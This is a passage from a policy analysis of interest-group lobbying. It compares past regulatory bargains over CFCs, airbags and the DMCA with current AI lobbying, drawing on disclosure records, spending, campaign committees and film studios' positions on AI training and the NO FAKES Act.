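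The accounts differ on whether industry diluted the regulation of CFCs. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right that DuPont played a key part in shaping the treaty, the company's support looks like brokerage, because governments would have found it much harder to regulate CFCs over the opposition of their largest producer. Greenpeace's account points to dilution, because it holds that the industry steered the world towards replacements that were also harmful. HCFCs still damage ozone, though less than CFCs, and HFCs warm the climate. Waxman and Markey's 2009 draft would have had the EPA phase down HFCs. Falkner (2005) treats it as an open question whether companies had come to dominate ozone policy altogether.

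Later events support the view that DuPont acted as a broker. Governments agreed to a full phase-out of CFCs at London in 1990, a few months after DuPont had warned against moving too fast. The company's support had helped to create a treaty that others could tighten without its consent. But that support had limits, and its testimony shows that DuPont wanted CFCs to end on a schedule that suited its factories.

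### Airbags: insurers go to court

Car insurers pay for crash injuries, so they gain when cars protect people better. Safer cars also cost them some money. Premiums eventually fall, and New York required insurers by law to take at least $50 a year off the premium for a car with airbags. Insurers also generally pay to replace an airbag after a crash. But these costs were small compared with the injury claims, so insurers' interests were only mildly split.

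Fewer than 20% of people in cars wore seat belts at the time, according to *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981). Federal regulators therefore wanted passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, and planned to require either airbags or automatic belts in new cars from 1982. Insurers lobbied for the rule. FEE, a free-market foundation, points out that airbags stood to save them millions of dollars in claims. Carmakers worried about being sued when an airbag failed to inflate.

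The Reagan administration revoked the rule in 1981. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the government had acted unlawfully, because it had dropped the whole requirement without considering whether to require airbags alone. The insurers wanted the rule restored as it was, without an exemption or softer wording.

They didn't get that. The court sent the matter back to the Transportation Department, whose 1984 replacement rule phased in passive restraints but would have lapsed if enough states had passed seat-belt laws. Congress required airbags in new cars in 1991. Consumer advocates had campaigned for the same thing throughout. At the Senate Finance Committee's hearing on *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags*, the witnesses included the head of an insurers' association, the Center for Auto Safety and a former federal safety chief.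 The alliance resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that the insurers, in the bootleggers' role, profited from fewer injuries.

Critics question whether the rule was worth rescuing, but hardly anyone accuses the insurers of weakening it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had sued to stop the mandate and lost, argues that the government imposed airbags without enough testing on the road. By October 1997, airbags had killed at least 85 people, 47 of them children, in low-speed crashes that the victims would otherwise have survived. Arnould and Grabowski's cost-benefit study had found a strong case for automatic belts but only a mixed one for airbags. Insurers profited from safety in general, but that didn't make them reliable judges of a particular device.

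### Copyright: two industries and one bill

In the 1990s, film studios and record companies wanted to sell their work over the internet but feared that everyone would copy it. Telephone companies and internet providers wanted the traffic that films and music would bring but feared being held liable for what their customers copied. A 1995 bill stalled because the two sides couldn't agree on that liability.

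A 1996 treaty gave the copyright owners a second chance by requiring countries to ban tools and methods for breaking digital locks. The copyright industries lobbied for a very broad ban. Litman (2020), in *Statement of Jessica Litman*, recalls that members of Congress treated this ban and the providers' protection from liability as a package and refused to pass one without the other.

In *Statement of Senior Judge Edward J. Damich* (2020), Damich, who worked for Senator Orrin Hatch, describes the talks that Hatch held from January to April 1998. He says that the copyright owners began by claiming that every copy made on the internet needed permission, while the providers compared themselves to telephone companies, which take no interest in what callers say. The providers soon accepted that they should remove infringing files when an owner complained, but the owners also wanted them to monitor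 their systems.

The hardest question was what a provider should do about copying that nobody had reported. Hatch pressed the two sides to compromise on the word "apparent", so a provider would lose its protection if it ignored facts that made infringement apparent. Providers also had to cut off repeat offenders, but they had no general duty to monitor. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act became law on 28 October 1998.

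The case for brokerage is stronger here than in the other fights, because Congress had already tried and failed to pass a copyright bill without the deal. But the deal disappointed some of the people it was meant to help. Steve Metalitz, former counsel to a coalition of copyright owners, argues in *First DMCA Hearing Questions* that courts have read the providers' duties so loosely that providers are nearly immune even when they ignore obvious infringement. He would call the safe harbours, the clauses protecting providers, the weak half of the law.

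Litman thinks almost the reverse. In her view, the safe harbours made email, cloud storage and social media possible, while the ban on breaking locks has done little to stop piracy. Manufacturers of printers, garage door openers and tractors have used the ban against rival parts and independent repairs. Members of Congress had urged the copyright owners to accept an exception for fair use, the right to copy in limited ways without permission, but the owners refused. Instead, users got a hearing every three years where they can ask for temporary exemptions. So some of the harm from the bargain fell on people who had less power in the talks.

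It also fell on companies that didn't exist yet. Metalitz notes that the regional telephone companies led the providers' side, and that many of the services the law now affects most came later. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed providers' liability further, ruling in a case against the internet company Cox that contributory infringement requires intent (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Providers with less to fear from a lawsuit have less reason to keep their side of the 1998 deal.

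### What separates the cases

Four cases can't establish a rule, and these four are a biased selection because they are famous and three ended in lasting regulation. When a group quietly persuades a committee chair to drop a bill, few people write a history of it. Several of the witnesses also took part: Damich worked for Hatch, Metalitz represented copyright owners, and Pooley joined one of the groups he had written about. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can find conditions that fit them, so the conditions below are guesses to test on AI.

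| Case | Remedy available? | Group's gain from the rule | If nobody made a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Carbon capture, unproven at scale | Mainly free permits | EPA regulation | Passed the House only |
| Ozone | Replacement chemicals in development | New, more profitable products | American limits on CFCs | Treaty, later tightened |
| Airbags | Yes | Fewer injury claims | The rule stayed revoked | Court overturned the revocation; a new rule and then a law followed |
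| Copyright | Digital locks, which proved weak | Online sales, or protection from lawsuits | Courts would decide | Law with both halves |

DuPont and the coal miners were both being asked to give up a product. DuPont could sell another one, so the same company bore the loss and collected the gain. Miners had no share in the profits of wind or gas, and most couldn't take their jobs elsewhere. Carbon capture, the only remedy that would have kept them working, wasn't ready. Trisko told the Senate in October 2009 that any coal plant meant to capture its carbon by 2020 should already be in design. The bill's 2020 target worried him much more than its 83% cut by 2050, which suggests that groups whose jobs can't move may accept a strict rule if it comes late enough.

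The insurers' gain was steadier than USCAP's. A car insurer saves money on each injury that doesn't happen, whoever controls Congress. The utilities' gain consisted largely of permits that a later Congress could take back, so they had good reason to keep lobbying through other channels too. The insurers also needed to persuade only the courts to overturn the revocation, whereas USCAP needed 60 senators. Insurers of AI risk may have a similar interest in fewer injuries, if they can measure them.

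In three of the fights, a group that refused to bargain could expect something worse than a deal. Internet providers faced courts that were moving towards holding them liable, and DuPont faced American limits on CFCs. The coal industry faced EPA regulation of greenhouse gases, a threat that brought the miners' union into the talks. But after 2010 Republicans in Congress tried to end the agency's power to regulate those gases, which gave opponents who expected them to succeed little reason to bargain. State AI laws now put similar pressure on AI developers, though they can hope that Congress will override the laws.

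## What do lobbying records show about these groups, and what do they hide?

To test whether the guesses from older fights hold for AI, we need to know what each group has asked lawmakers for. In the United States, the obvious source is the quarterly reports that lobbyists file with Congress, which anyone can read online. They are good evidence of who lobbied and which bills they followed, but much weaker evidence of what anyone wanted.

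### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, to file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who spends an afternoon with a senator usually doesn't count.

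The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, filed a typical report on 20 April 2026. The report first names the client, which is the association itself because it does its own lobbying. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client. The report then gives the association's total spending for the quarter, $1.48 million, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Organisations can also calculate their totals using definitions from tax law, which include some state lobbying and some appeals to the public, so two groups' totals may not cover the same activities.

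The filer then sorts its work under general issue codes, chosen from a fixed list that has no code for AI. The association's codes included consumer issues, finance, labour, and science and technology. Under each code, the filer describes the specific issues in its own words. Under science and technology, the association listed "legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products" and dozens of bills, including the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies for harm, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital replicas. For each code, the filer also names its lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

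Filers don't have to give their position on any bill or break down their reported total by issue. They list "the Senate" rather than the senators they met, so a report can't show whether an insurer spoke to the committee chair who later held up a bill. They can also leave out letters to Congress, public advertising, and most lobbying of state legislatures, which have their own disclosure rules and have passed most of the country's AI laws.

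Lobbying records don't show which position a group took, but this hardly matters when the group has one clear interest. Trial lawyers earn fees by suing companies, so we can guess what their association thinks of a bill that lets more people sue. We can't make the same guess about a group with split interests. A film studio that lists "artificial intelligence" as a lobbying issue might be asking for payment when developers copy its films, fewer limits on its own use of AI, or both.

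The descriptions can also be out of date. In its report for January to March 2026, the association still listed the "AI moratorium" in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, although the Senate had removed that provision the previous July. The association's staff probably copied the entry from an earlier report.

### Counting AI lobbyists

The most thorough recent count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours AI regulation. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same three years, and the number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres rose from 68 to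 406.

Public Citizen's best-known figure, that 82% of AI lobbyists represent corporations or their trade groups, is a share of lobbyist-client pairs rather than of people. Tanglis and O'Grady count a lobbyist once for each client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. They found 6,110 pairs in 2025, of which 5,016 had a corporate client. The other 18% includes universities, advocacy groups and unions. An earlier Public Citizen study, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted unions separately for 2023 and found that 12 unions had 79 lobbyists between them, about 2% of the total. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association alone had 30 that year, the eighth most of any client.

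The totals for whole industries need care. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 54 media and entertainment clients had 434 lobbyists in 2025, but the category includes Meta and Google along with Netflix and News Corp. The total is therefore a poor measure of Hollywood's lobbying, since it counts two of the largest AI developers. The defence figure of 57 clients and 259 lobbyists has a different problem, because the researchers had to combine several industry groups to get it. Anduril, which makes AI-powered drones, had 35 lobbyists, more than the chipmaker Nvidia. Palantir, which sells software for defence and surveillance, had 16.

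Keyword counts like these overstate AI lobbying because most lobbyists work on many subjects. Under the code for government issues, the trial lawyers' report lists 11 lobbyists and about 40 items, only one of which mentions AI by name. A keyword search would count all 11 as AI lobbyists, even if only one of them ever discussed the moratorium. Counting money this way is even less accurate. If the association put 5% of its effort into AI, it spent $74,000 on the subject that quarter, but a search that credits the whole report to AI would count all $1.48 million. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, reported that groups that worked on AI spent $957 million on lobbying in 2023, but that total covers all their issues.

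Counting lobbyists also treats each person named on a form as if they worked full time for the client. Paramount Skydance, a film and television company, hired three outside firms in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1 (2026). It paid one firm $120,000 and had 14 of that firm's lobbyists on the account, or about $8,600 each. It paid another firm $40,000 for the one lobbyist it had on the account. The first firm had 14 times as many lobbyists on the account as the second but received three times as much money. A reader would also have to find all three firms' reports to learn that Paramount had paid them $220,000 in total.

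The same searches also miss AI lobbying that filers describe in other words. A studio that writes only "general copyright issues" may have spent the whole quarter lobbying on AI training data. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a client that writes "energy infrastructure" when it means data centres. They also point out that data centre companies argue for their interests in meetings about electricity markets, which don't appear in lobbying reports.

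The errors push the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The growth in the count is more reliable than its level because Public Citizen applied the same search to every year, though some of the growth may come from lobbyists adding "AI" to descriptions of old work. The head of one tech lobbying group told Bloomberg Government that most people who used to lobby on technology now probably call themselves AI lobbyists (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). Tanglis and O'Grady go further than their data when they write that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation," because their count includes companies that asked for rules as well as companies that fought them.

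### How much they spend

Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. Since firms don't have to divide their income by issue, it counted all the income on any report that contained one of its keywords, which included "GPU," "internet of things" and "smart glasses." But it left out companies' spending on their own lobbyists, which runs to millions of dollars for the largest companies.

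*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Government's analysts found more than $53 million in AI lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Three quarters at that rate would total $117 million, well above the $92 million in the earlier analysis, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing and shouldn't go on one chart.

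Totals for single companies are easier to interpret, at least for companies whose main business is AI. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the quarter, its highest total yet, and Microsoft spent $2.69 million. Meta spent the most, at $5.99 million. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million from January to June.

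Even these figures vary by source. Axios reported that Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, while Issue One (2026) reported that its parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million. The two totals may come from different sets of lobbying reports.

By comparison, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, spent $690,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). That total covered piracy, streaming, age verification and digital trade as well as AI. The association spent far less than Meta, but the studios have other kinds of influence, and they may need only one clause in a bill that Meta is trying to shape as a whole.

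### Reading the groups' own reports

Walt Disney's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter has five issue codes: communications, copyright, tax, trade and tourism. Disney lists "Artificial Intelligence Issues" under copyright, alongside the House and Senate versions of the NO FAKES Act. The six lobbyists named there are also the six named under communications, where they worked on college sports and children's privacy. Another film company's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the first quarter, lists AI under telecommunications and doesn't mention it by name under copyright. Someone who looked for AI only under copyright would find Disney's entry and miss the other company's.

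A labour organisation that files from the AFL-CIO's headquarters building disclosed more, writing "Support for" before three AI bills in its *Lobbying Report* (2026). The law doesn't require filers to give their positions, but they can.

| Filer | AI items listed | Bodies contacted under that code | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, second quarter | "Artificial Intelligence Issues"; NO FAKES Act | Both chambers, White House offices, Copyright Office, patent office | None given |
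| Second film company, first quarter | "Artificial Intelligence"; NO FAKES Act; Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Both chambers, Executive Office of the President | None given |
| Labour organisation, 2026 | Copyright and AI; AI Labeling Act; CLEAR Act; TRAIN Act | Both chambers | Supports the three bills |

The labour organisation's bills deal with labels on AI output and transparency about what developers copy. Theory predicts that a group with split interests will prefer narrow rules like these. The report can't show whether the organisation also cared about broader safety rules but left them to others.

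Insurers' filings show most clearly that listing a bill does not reveal a group's view of it. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies' *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter begins with more than 100 bills on disasters. One would abolish FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and replace it with grants to the states. Another would raise FEMA to cabinet level. The association is unlikely to want both, but it lists them in the same way. An AI bill on a list like this could be one that the insurers wrote, hoped to kill, or were only monitoring.

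Trade associations say more in public. On 18 June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act. That day the Motion Picture Association applauded the vote and urged Congress to pass the bill quickly (*MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Disney, a member of the association, listed the bill without comment in its lobbying report for the same quarter. Together, the two documents reasonably suggest that Disney lobbied for the bill. They don't show whether Disney asked for changes to the text before the vote, and that information is needed to tell dilution from brokerage.

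Public statements are selective too. In March 2026, the Motion Picture Association welcomed the White House's proposed national framework for AI and commended the administration for acknowledging disagreement over unauthorised training. But according to its full title, *MPA Statement on White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to the section on intellectual property and creators. It therefore isn't evidence of the studios' view on federal preemption, the most disputed part of the framework.

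A defence contractor's aims are harder to work out, partly because it may hire the same lobbyists as other companies. The lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck has worked for Palantir, Nvidia and Paramount Skydance. So a single firm may work on AI for a defence contractor, its chip supplier and a studio in the same quarter, though each has different worries about the technology. The firm's separate reports show who paid it, but not how it handles a bill on which its clients disagree.

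### Where groups do state their positions

Public consultations produce written records of groups' views on proposed rules. The European Commission held one in 2020, before drafting the EU's AI Act, and received 1,216 replies. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) leaves out replies from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, and analyses the remaining 505. About 40% of these came from companies and business associations.

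Respondents had rated how important it was for the law to include six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six answers into a score for how strict a law each respondent wanted. Businesses averaged 4.18, universities and research institutes 4.54, and non-governmental organisations 4.72. A mixed category that included trade unions and public authorities averaged 4.76. Businesses did score lower than the others, but every group averaged above 4.

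The comparison between kinds of business matters more for split-interest groups. Technology companies wanted about as strict a law as other companies (4.06 versus 4.22), and the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The other companies seemed more worried about AI, though the evidence for that is weaker. So firms that mainly use AI were not clearly keener on binding rules than firms that make it, as we would expect if a broad rule burdens users as well as developers.

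In written comments to the same consultation, groups described the same proposal differently. Thales, a French aerospace and defence company, complained that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities." The act does not cover military systems, so Thales's stake was in its civilian products. A European trade union body wanted to ban machine-learning software that makes decisions about workers unless the software can explain those decisions.

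But companies risked little by giving high scores in a questionnaire. Nobody asked them how much they would pay for human oversight, or which of the six requirements they would give up to get the others. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had settled its position on the actual text, about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. The letter fits the idea of strategic accommodation, although the signatories were not necessarily from the companies that had answered in 2020, and AI had changed a good deal in between.

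Tallberg and colleagues also found that businesses and other groups disagreed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. If that holds outside Europe, the two should disagree more in the United States than in Europe, though nobody has given American groups the same questionnaire.

American agencies do collect comments on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations on AI and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from companies. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues think companies may describe their own experience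 and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, a studio's comment and the Motion Picture Association's are best read together as one submission.

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in comments but did not record which policy each comment supported, and they couldn't measure whether agencies were persuaded. They cite other research on 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. So a group named in the final document may not have changed the rule.

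They also removed short comments and mass campaigns, because earlier work had found that such campaigns have little effect on final rules. One example is a pair of nearly identical comments, from an animation artist and the owner of a small entertainment business, both objecting to special exemptions in copyright law for AI companies. This was a sensible choice for a study of evidence, but it means that organised letter-writing by creative workers, which doesn't have to appear in lobbying reports, is missing from this record as well.

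### Campaign committees

A third set of records, at the Federal Election Commission, covers money for elections. Super PACs are campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and they must name their donors. The largest one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The PAC favours one national standard over separate state laws. Meta has funded its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which works on state elections.

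On the other side, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Public First Action is a nonprofit, not a super PAC, so it generally doesn't have to name its donors. We know about this gift because Anthropic announced it.

These backers are AI companies, their executives and their investors. Studios, insurers, defence contractors and unions mostly give through older committees, which support candidates for many reasons, so their donations are even weaker evidence of what they want on AI than a line in a lobbying report. But Andreessen Horowitz, which funds Leading the Future and had 42 AI lobbyists of its own in 2025, also invests in the defence contractor Anduril. A contractor with such an investor can benefit from a campaign against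 state AI laws without donating to it.

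## Why do film studios both fight and use generative AI, and what have they won?

Film studios have left a fuller record of what they want from AI than most groups that lobby on it. Besides filing lobbying reports, they have sued AI developers, signed contracts with them and sent Congress line-by-line comments on a draft bill.

### Lawsuits and licences

The studios mainly object that developers trained image and video generators on studio films, and that the generators now produce recognisable characters for anyone who asks. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation company, in June 2025. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney too in September, and the three companies then jointly sued MiniMax, a Chinese developer of video generators.

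Cease-and-desist letters can get results faster than lawsuits. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched a video generator called Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, and the Motion Picture Association objected the same day. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony then each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. On 20 February the association sent its own, its first to a major AI company. ByteDance had already promised safeguards, but the association wanted the specific steps in writing within a week. The association's *Fostering Responsible Innovation* reports that ByteDance has since added new guardrails, but it doesn't claim that the infringement has stopped, and the association is still monitoring the service.

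The association treated OpenAI more mildly. When OpenAI released its video generator, Sora 2, in the autumn of 2025, the association criticised it in a public statement but sent no letter. That December, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora. In the same week, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging infringement on a "massive scale", as quoted in TheWrap's *MPA Endorses Trump's National AI Plan, Pushes for Copyright Protections*. Disney evidently accepts AI-generated versions of its characters when it has agreed the terms.

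Studios also use AI. Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and that the work took about a tenth of the usual time. Lionsgate, a smaller studio outside the association, agreed in 2024 to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library for use in Lionsgate productions. Studios also want to own what they make with AI. In 2023 the association told the Copyright Office that the office's rules on AI-assisted work risked overlooking the human creativity involved.

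In the earlier worked example, licences reduced a group's loss from AI and so turned it against a broad rule. Disney's experience suggests that this effect can wear off. OpenAI has since shut down Sora, the main product Disney's licence covered, so Disney now has more to gain from rules on copying than it had in December 2025.

Amazon was not among the six studios the association listed as members in 2024, but it was on the list by 2026. Amazon builds AI models and is a large investor in Anthropic, so the association now represents a company that trains AI alongside companies that object to how AI is trained. Several of the association's positions predate Amazon's membership, so Amazon can't be the reason for them. But having Amazon as a member makes the association unlikely to lead a campaign for strict rules on developers.

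### Why the studios prefer judges to Congress

When the Motion Picture Association welcomed the White House framework in March 2026, it agreed with the administration that courts should settle disputes over unauthorised training. It added that fair use needs case-by-case analysis rather than "bright-line rules".

This was a friendly response to a president who had said the previous July that he didn't think AI companies could pay for all the copyrighted material they train on. But the studios had a good reason to leave the law alone. A developer that copies a film without permission has to persuade a judge that the copying was fair use. If Congress wrote a special rule for training, it might be better or worse for the studios, and the AI companies would have far more money to spend on shaping it. The uncertainty also helps the studios sell licences, because a developer that might lose in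 court has a reason to buy one.

By leaving the matter to judges, the studios risk a higher court ruling that training is fair use. They would then have to ask Congress to reverse the ruling, with less to offer in return. Relying on the courts also favours companies that can afford years of litigation over freelance illustrators. Some of the studios' allies want more from Congress. The labour organisation based in the AFL-CIO's building supports bills that would make developers disclose what they copy, and the head of the National Music Publishers' Association has called for protection against unlicensed training.

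British creative industries had to fight the kind of statute that American studios fear. In December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that would let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Musicians, authors, newspapers and film companies campaigned against it. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose which works they had used, and the Commons rejected the idea each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without the disclosure duty, though it required ministers to report on copyright and AI. In March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option, so British creators had held off the exception. American studios have not yet faced such a proposal from their own government, so they can wait for the courts.

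### A right over one's own voice and face

The studios make an exception to this caution for digital replicas, where they are asking Congress for a new law. Senators Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis, both Republicans, published a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023. They introduced bills in 2024 and 2025, and the current one, S.4591, on 20 May 2026.

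The No Fakes Act would give every person a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. Someone who found an unauthorised replica of themselves online could sue whoever distributed it and tell the platform to take it down. A platform that knowingly hosted the replica would also be liable. Damages could reach $750,000 per work for a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would also ban products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas. People could license the right or leave it to their heirs. It would end no later than 70 years after death, according to Manfredi's *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (2026).

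Such a right threatens studios because they make films about real people. Most states already have a right of publicity, which stops a company from using somebody's face in an advertisement or on a mug without permission. These laws generally don't cover films, books or news. The NO FAKES Act would apply to films and songs, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising.

The association's lawyer explained the worry to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024, arguing that courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law restricting speech survives only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more than it has to (Sheffner, 2024, *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*). He said that protecting a working actor's livelihood might qualify, but stopping the makers of *Forrest Gump* from showing Tom Hanks with President Kennedy would not. He also wanted exemptions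 written into the statute, because a film-maker who has to argue the First Amendment in court can spend years there before winning. When a convicted murderer sued over a television film about his case, the broadcaster needed eight years to defeat him.

Sheffner went through the draft clause by clause, so it is possible to check what the studios got.

| Clause | 2023 draft | Studios' request in 2024 | 2026 bill |
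|---|---|---|---|
| How realistic a replica must be | "Nearly indistinguishable", in brackets as undecided | Keep the phrase | "Highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" |
| Whose likeness | Any individual's | For performers, only replicas that replace work they do for a living | Any individual's, with less liability for a chance resemblance to someone who isn't famous |
| After death | 70 years | No protection | Up to 70 years |
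| Films about real people | Exempt "regardless of the degree of [dramatization]" | Say "fictionalization" instead, but don't exempt deceptive works | Exemptions remain, including for parody, news and documentaries |

The studios lost their preferred phrase but did well on the definition. Sheffner had asked that the law cover only highly realistic representations, so that a cartoon of Bono on *South Park* would stay legal. The definition in U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) uses almost the same words, so it excludes a cartoon Bono, which is readily identifiable but not highly realistic. The studios also got the word "fictionalization", which appeared in the bill the senators introduced three months after his testimony. Much as he had suggested, that bill withheld the exemption from works that create a false impression of being authentic recordings.

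The studios lost on whether the right should cover the dead. Sheffner had argued that protection for the dead could not survive strict scrutiny, because the dead have no livelihood to protect and their heirs' wish for income is not a compelling interest. The sponsors kept that protection, and in committee they added a procedure for registering rights for people who died within the ten years before the law takes effect.

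The studios got about half of what they wanted on state law. Sheffner had asked Congress to override existing state laws wherever they apply to films and other expressive works, but to leave the older advertising laws in place. S.4591 would override only future state laws on digital replicas, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which inspired parts of the bill, would stand. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, complains that the sponsors promised a uniform national standard and haven't delivered one.

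### What everyone else got

The text also accommodates other groups. One clause, similar to one in Tennessee's law, protects record labels that have contracts with recording artists. Streaming services got technical changes, though their trade association and Spotify both said in May 2026 that more work was needed. Nonprofit libraries, archives and universities got an exemption for non-commercial work.

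The current NO FAKES bill includes some protection for performers against the contracts they sign. Rothman (2023) warned in *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers' Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* that parts of the first draft undercut its aim of protecting artists. If performers can license the right to their digital replicas, a studio or label can ask a newcomer to sign that right away. According to the Free Speech Coalition's summary, *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), the current bill requires a licence from a living person to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years.

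The largest change in 2026 was for people whose posts a platform removes. Earlier versions required platforms to take down a replica after a complaint but gave the person who had posted it no formal way to object. The sponsors borrowed a remedy from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the product of Senator Hatch's bargain between copyright owners and internet providers. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

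1. The poster sends the platform a counter-notification that identifies the removed material, gives a name, address and telephone number, and carries a signature witnessed by a notary.
2. The poster swears, under penalty of perjury, that the material is not a replica, is an authorised one or falls under a named exemption, and explains why.
3. The poster accepts the jurisdiction of the federal courts.
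4. A platform that chooses to restore the material sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notification and waits at least 14 days.
5. If the complainant has not sued by then, the material goes back up.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a counter-notification would owe $25,000 or the actual damages plus legal fees, whichever is greater. The procedure is harsher than the one in the 1998 law it is modeled on. That law accepts an electronic signature without a notary, and it requires providers to restore the material if they want to keep their legal protection, whereas S.4591 would let a platform leave it down.

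### Where studios and unions part company

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supports the NO FAKES Act as strongly as the studios do. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) covers the union's open letter to Congress. Less than three years earlier, in 2023, actors had struck against the studios for 118 days, partly because they feared that studios would scan them once and reuse the replica indefinitely.

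Under the contract that ended the actors' strike, a studio needs a performer's consent to make a replica and must describe how it will use it. If the replica does work that the actor would otherwise have done on set, the studio must pay the actor for those days. Under the writers' contract, agreed a few weeks earlier after a 148-day strike, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. Neither contract banned studios from training models on members' past work, and the writers' guild only reserved the right to object.

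The actors' contract also covers members who have died, the group that Sheffner told Congress it could not constitutionally protect. He wrote in a footnote that parties to a contract may give up speech that the First Amendment protects, but that this doesn't allow Congress to ban the same speech. His argument is legally sound. A contract also leaves the studios more freedom than a law would, since they can renegotiate it every few years.

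A federal law would help the studios because a contract binds only the companies that signed it. The major studios must already ask actors for consent, while anonymous users of video generators do not have to. The NO FAKES Act would extend this duty to people who compete with the studios for viewers. This is close to Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists, with the studios as the bootleggers and actors and abuse victims as the Baptists.

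Actors won stronger protections in California than the federal bill offers. In September 2024 the governor signed two laws that SAG-AFTRA had supported. One voids vague contract clauses that would let a replica do a performer's work, if the performer negotiated without a lawyer or a union. The other lets heirs sue for at least $10,000 over an unauthorised replica of a dead performer in a film or recording. It exempts parody, news and biographical works with some fictionalisation, the kinds of exemption Sheffner had asked Congress for. But its main purpose is to protect dead performers in expressive works, and he had opposed such protection five months before. S.4591 would override only future state laws, so it would leave California's in force.

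So unions and studios lobby together against outsiders who copy performers, but they lobby separately on what the studios themselves may do. The actors also supported SB 1047, California's failed safety bill for frontier developers, while the studios said much less on that subject.

### The free speech objection

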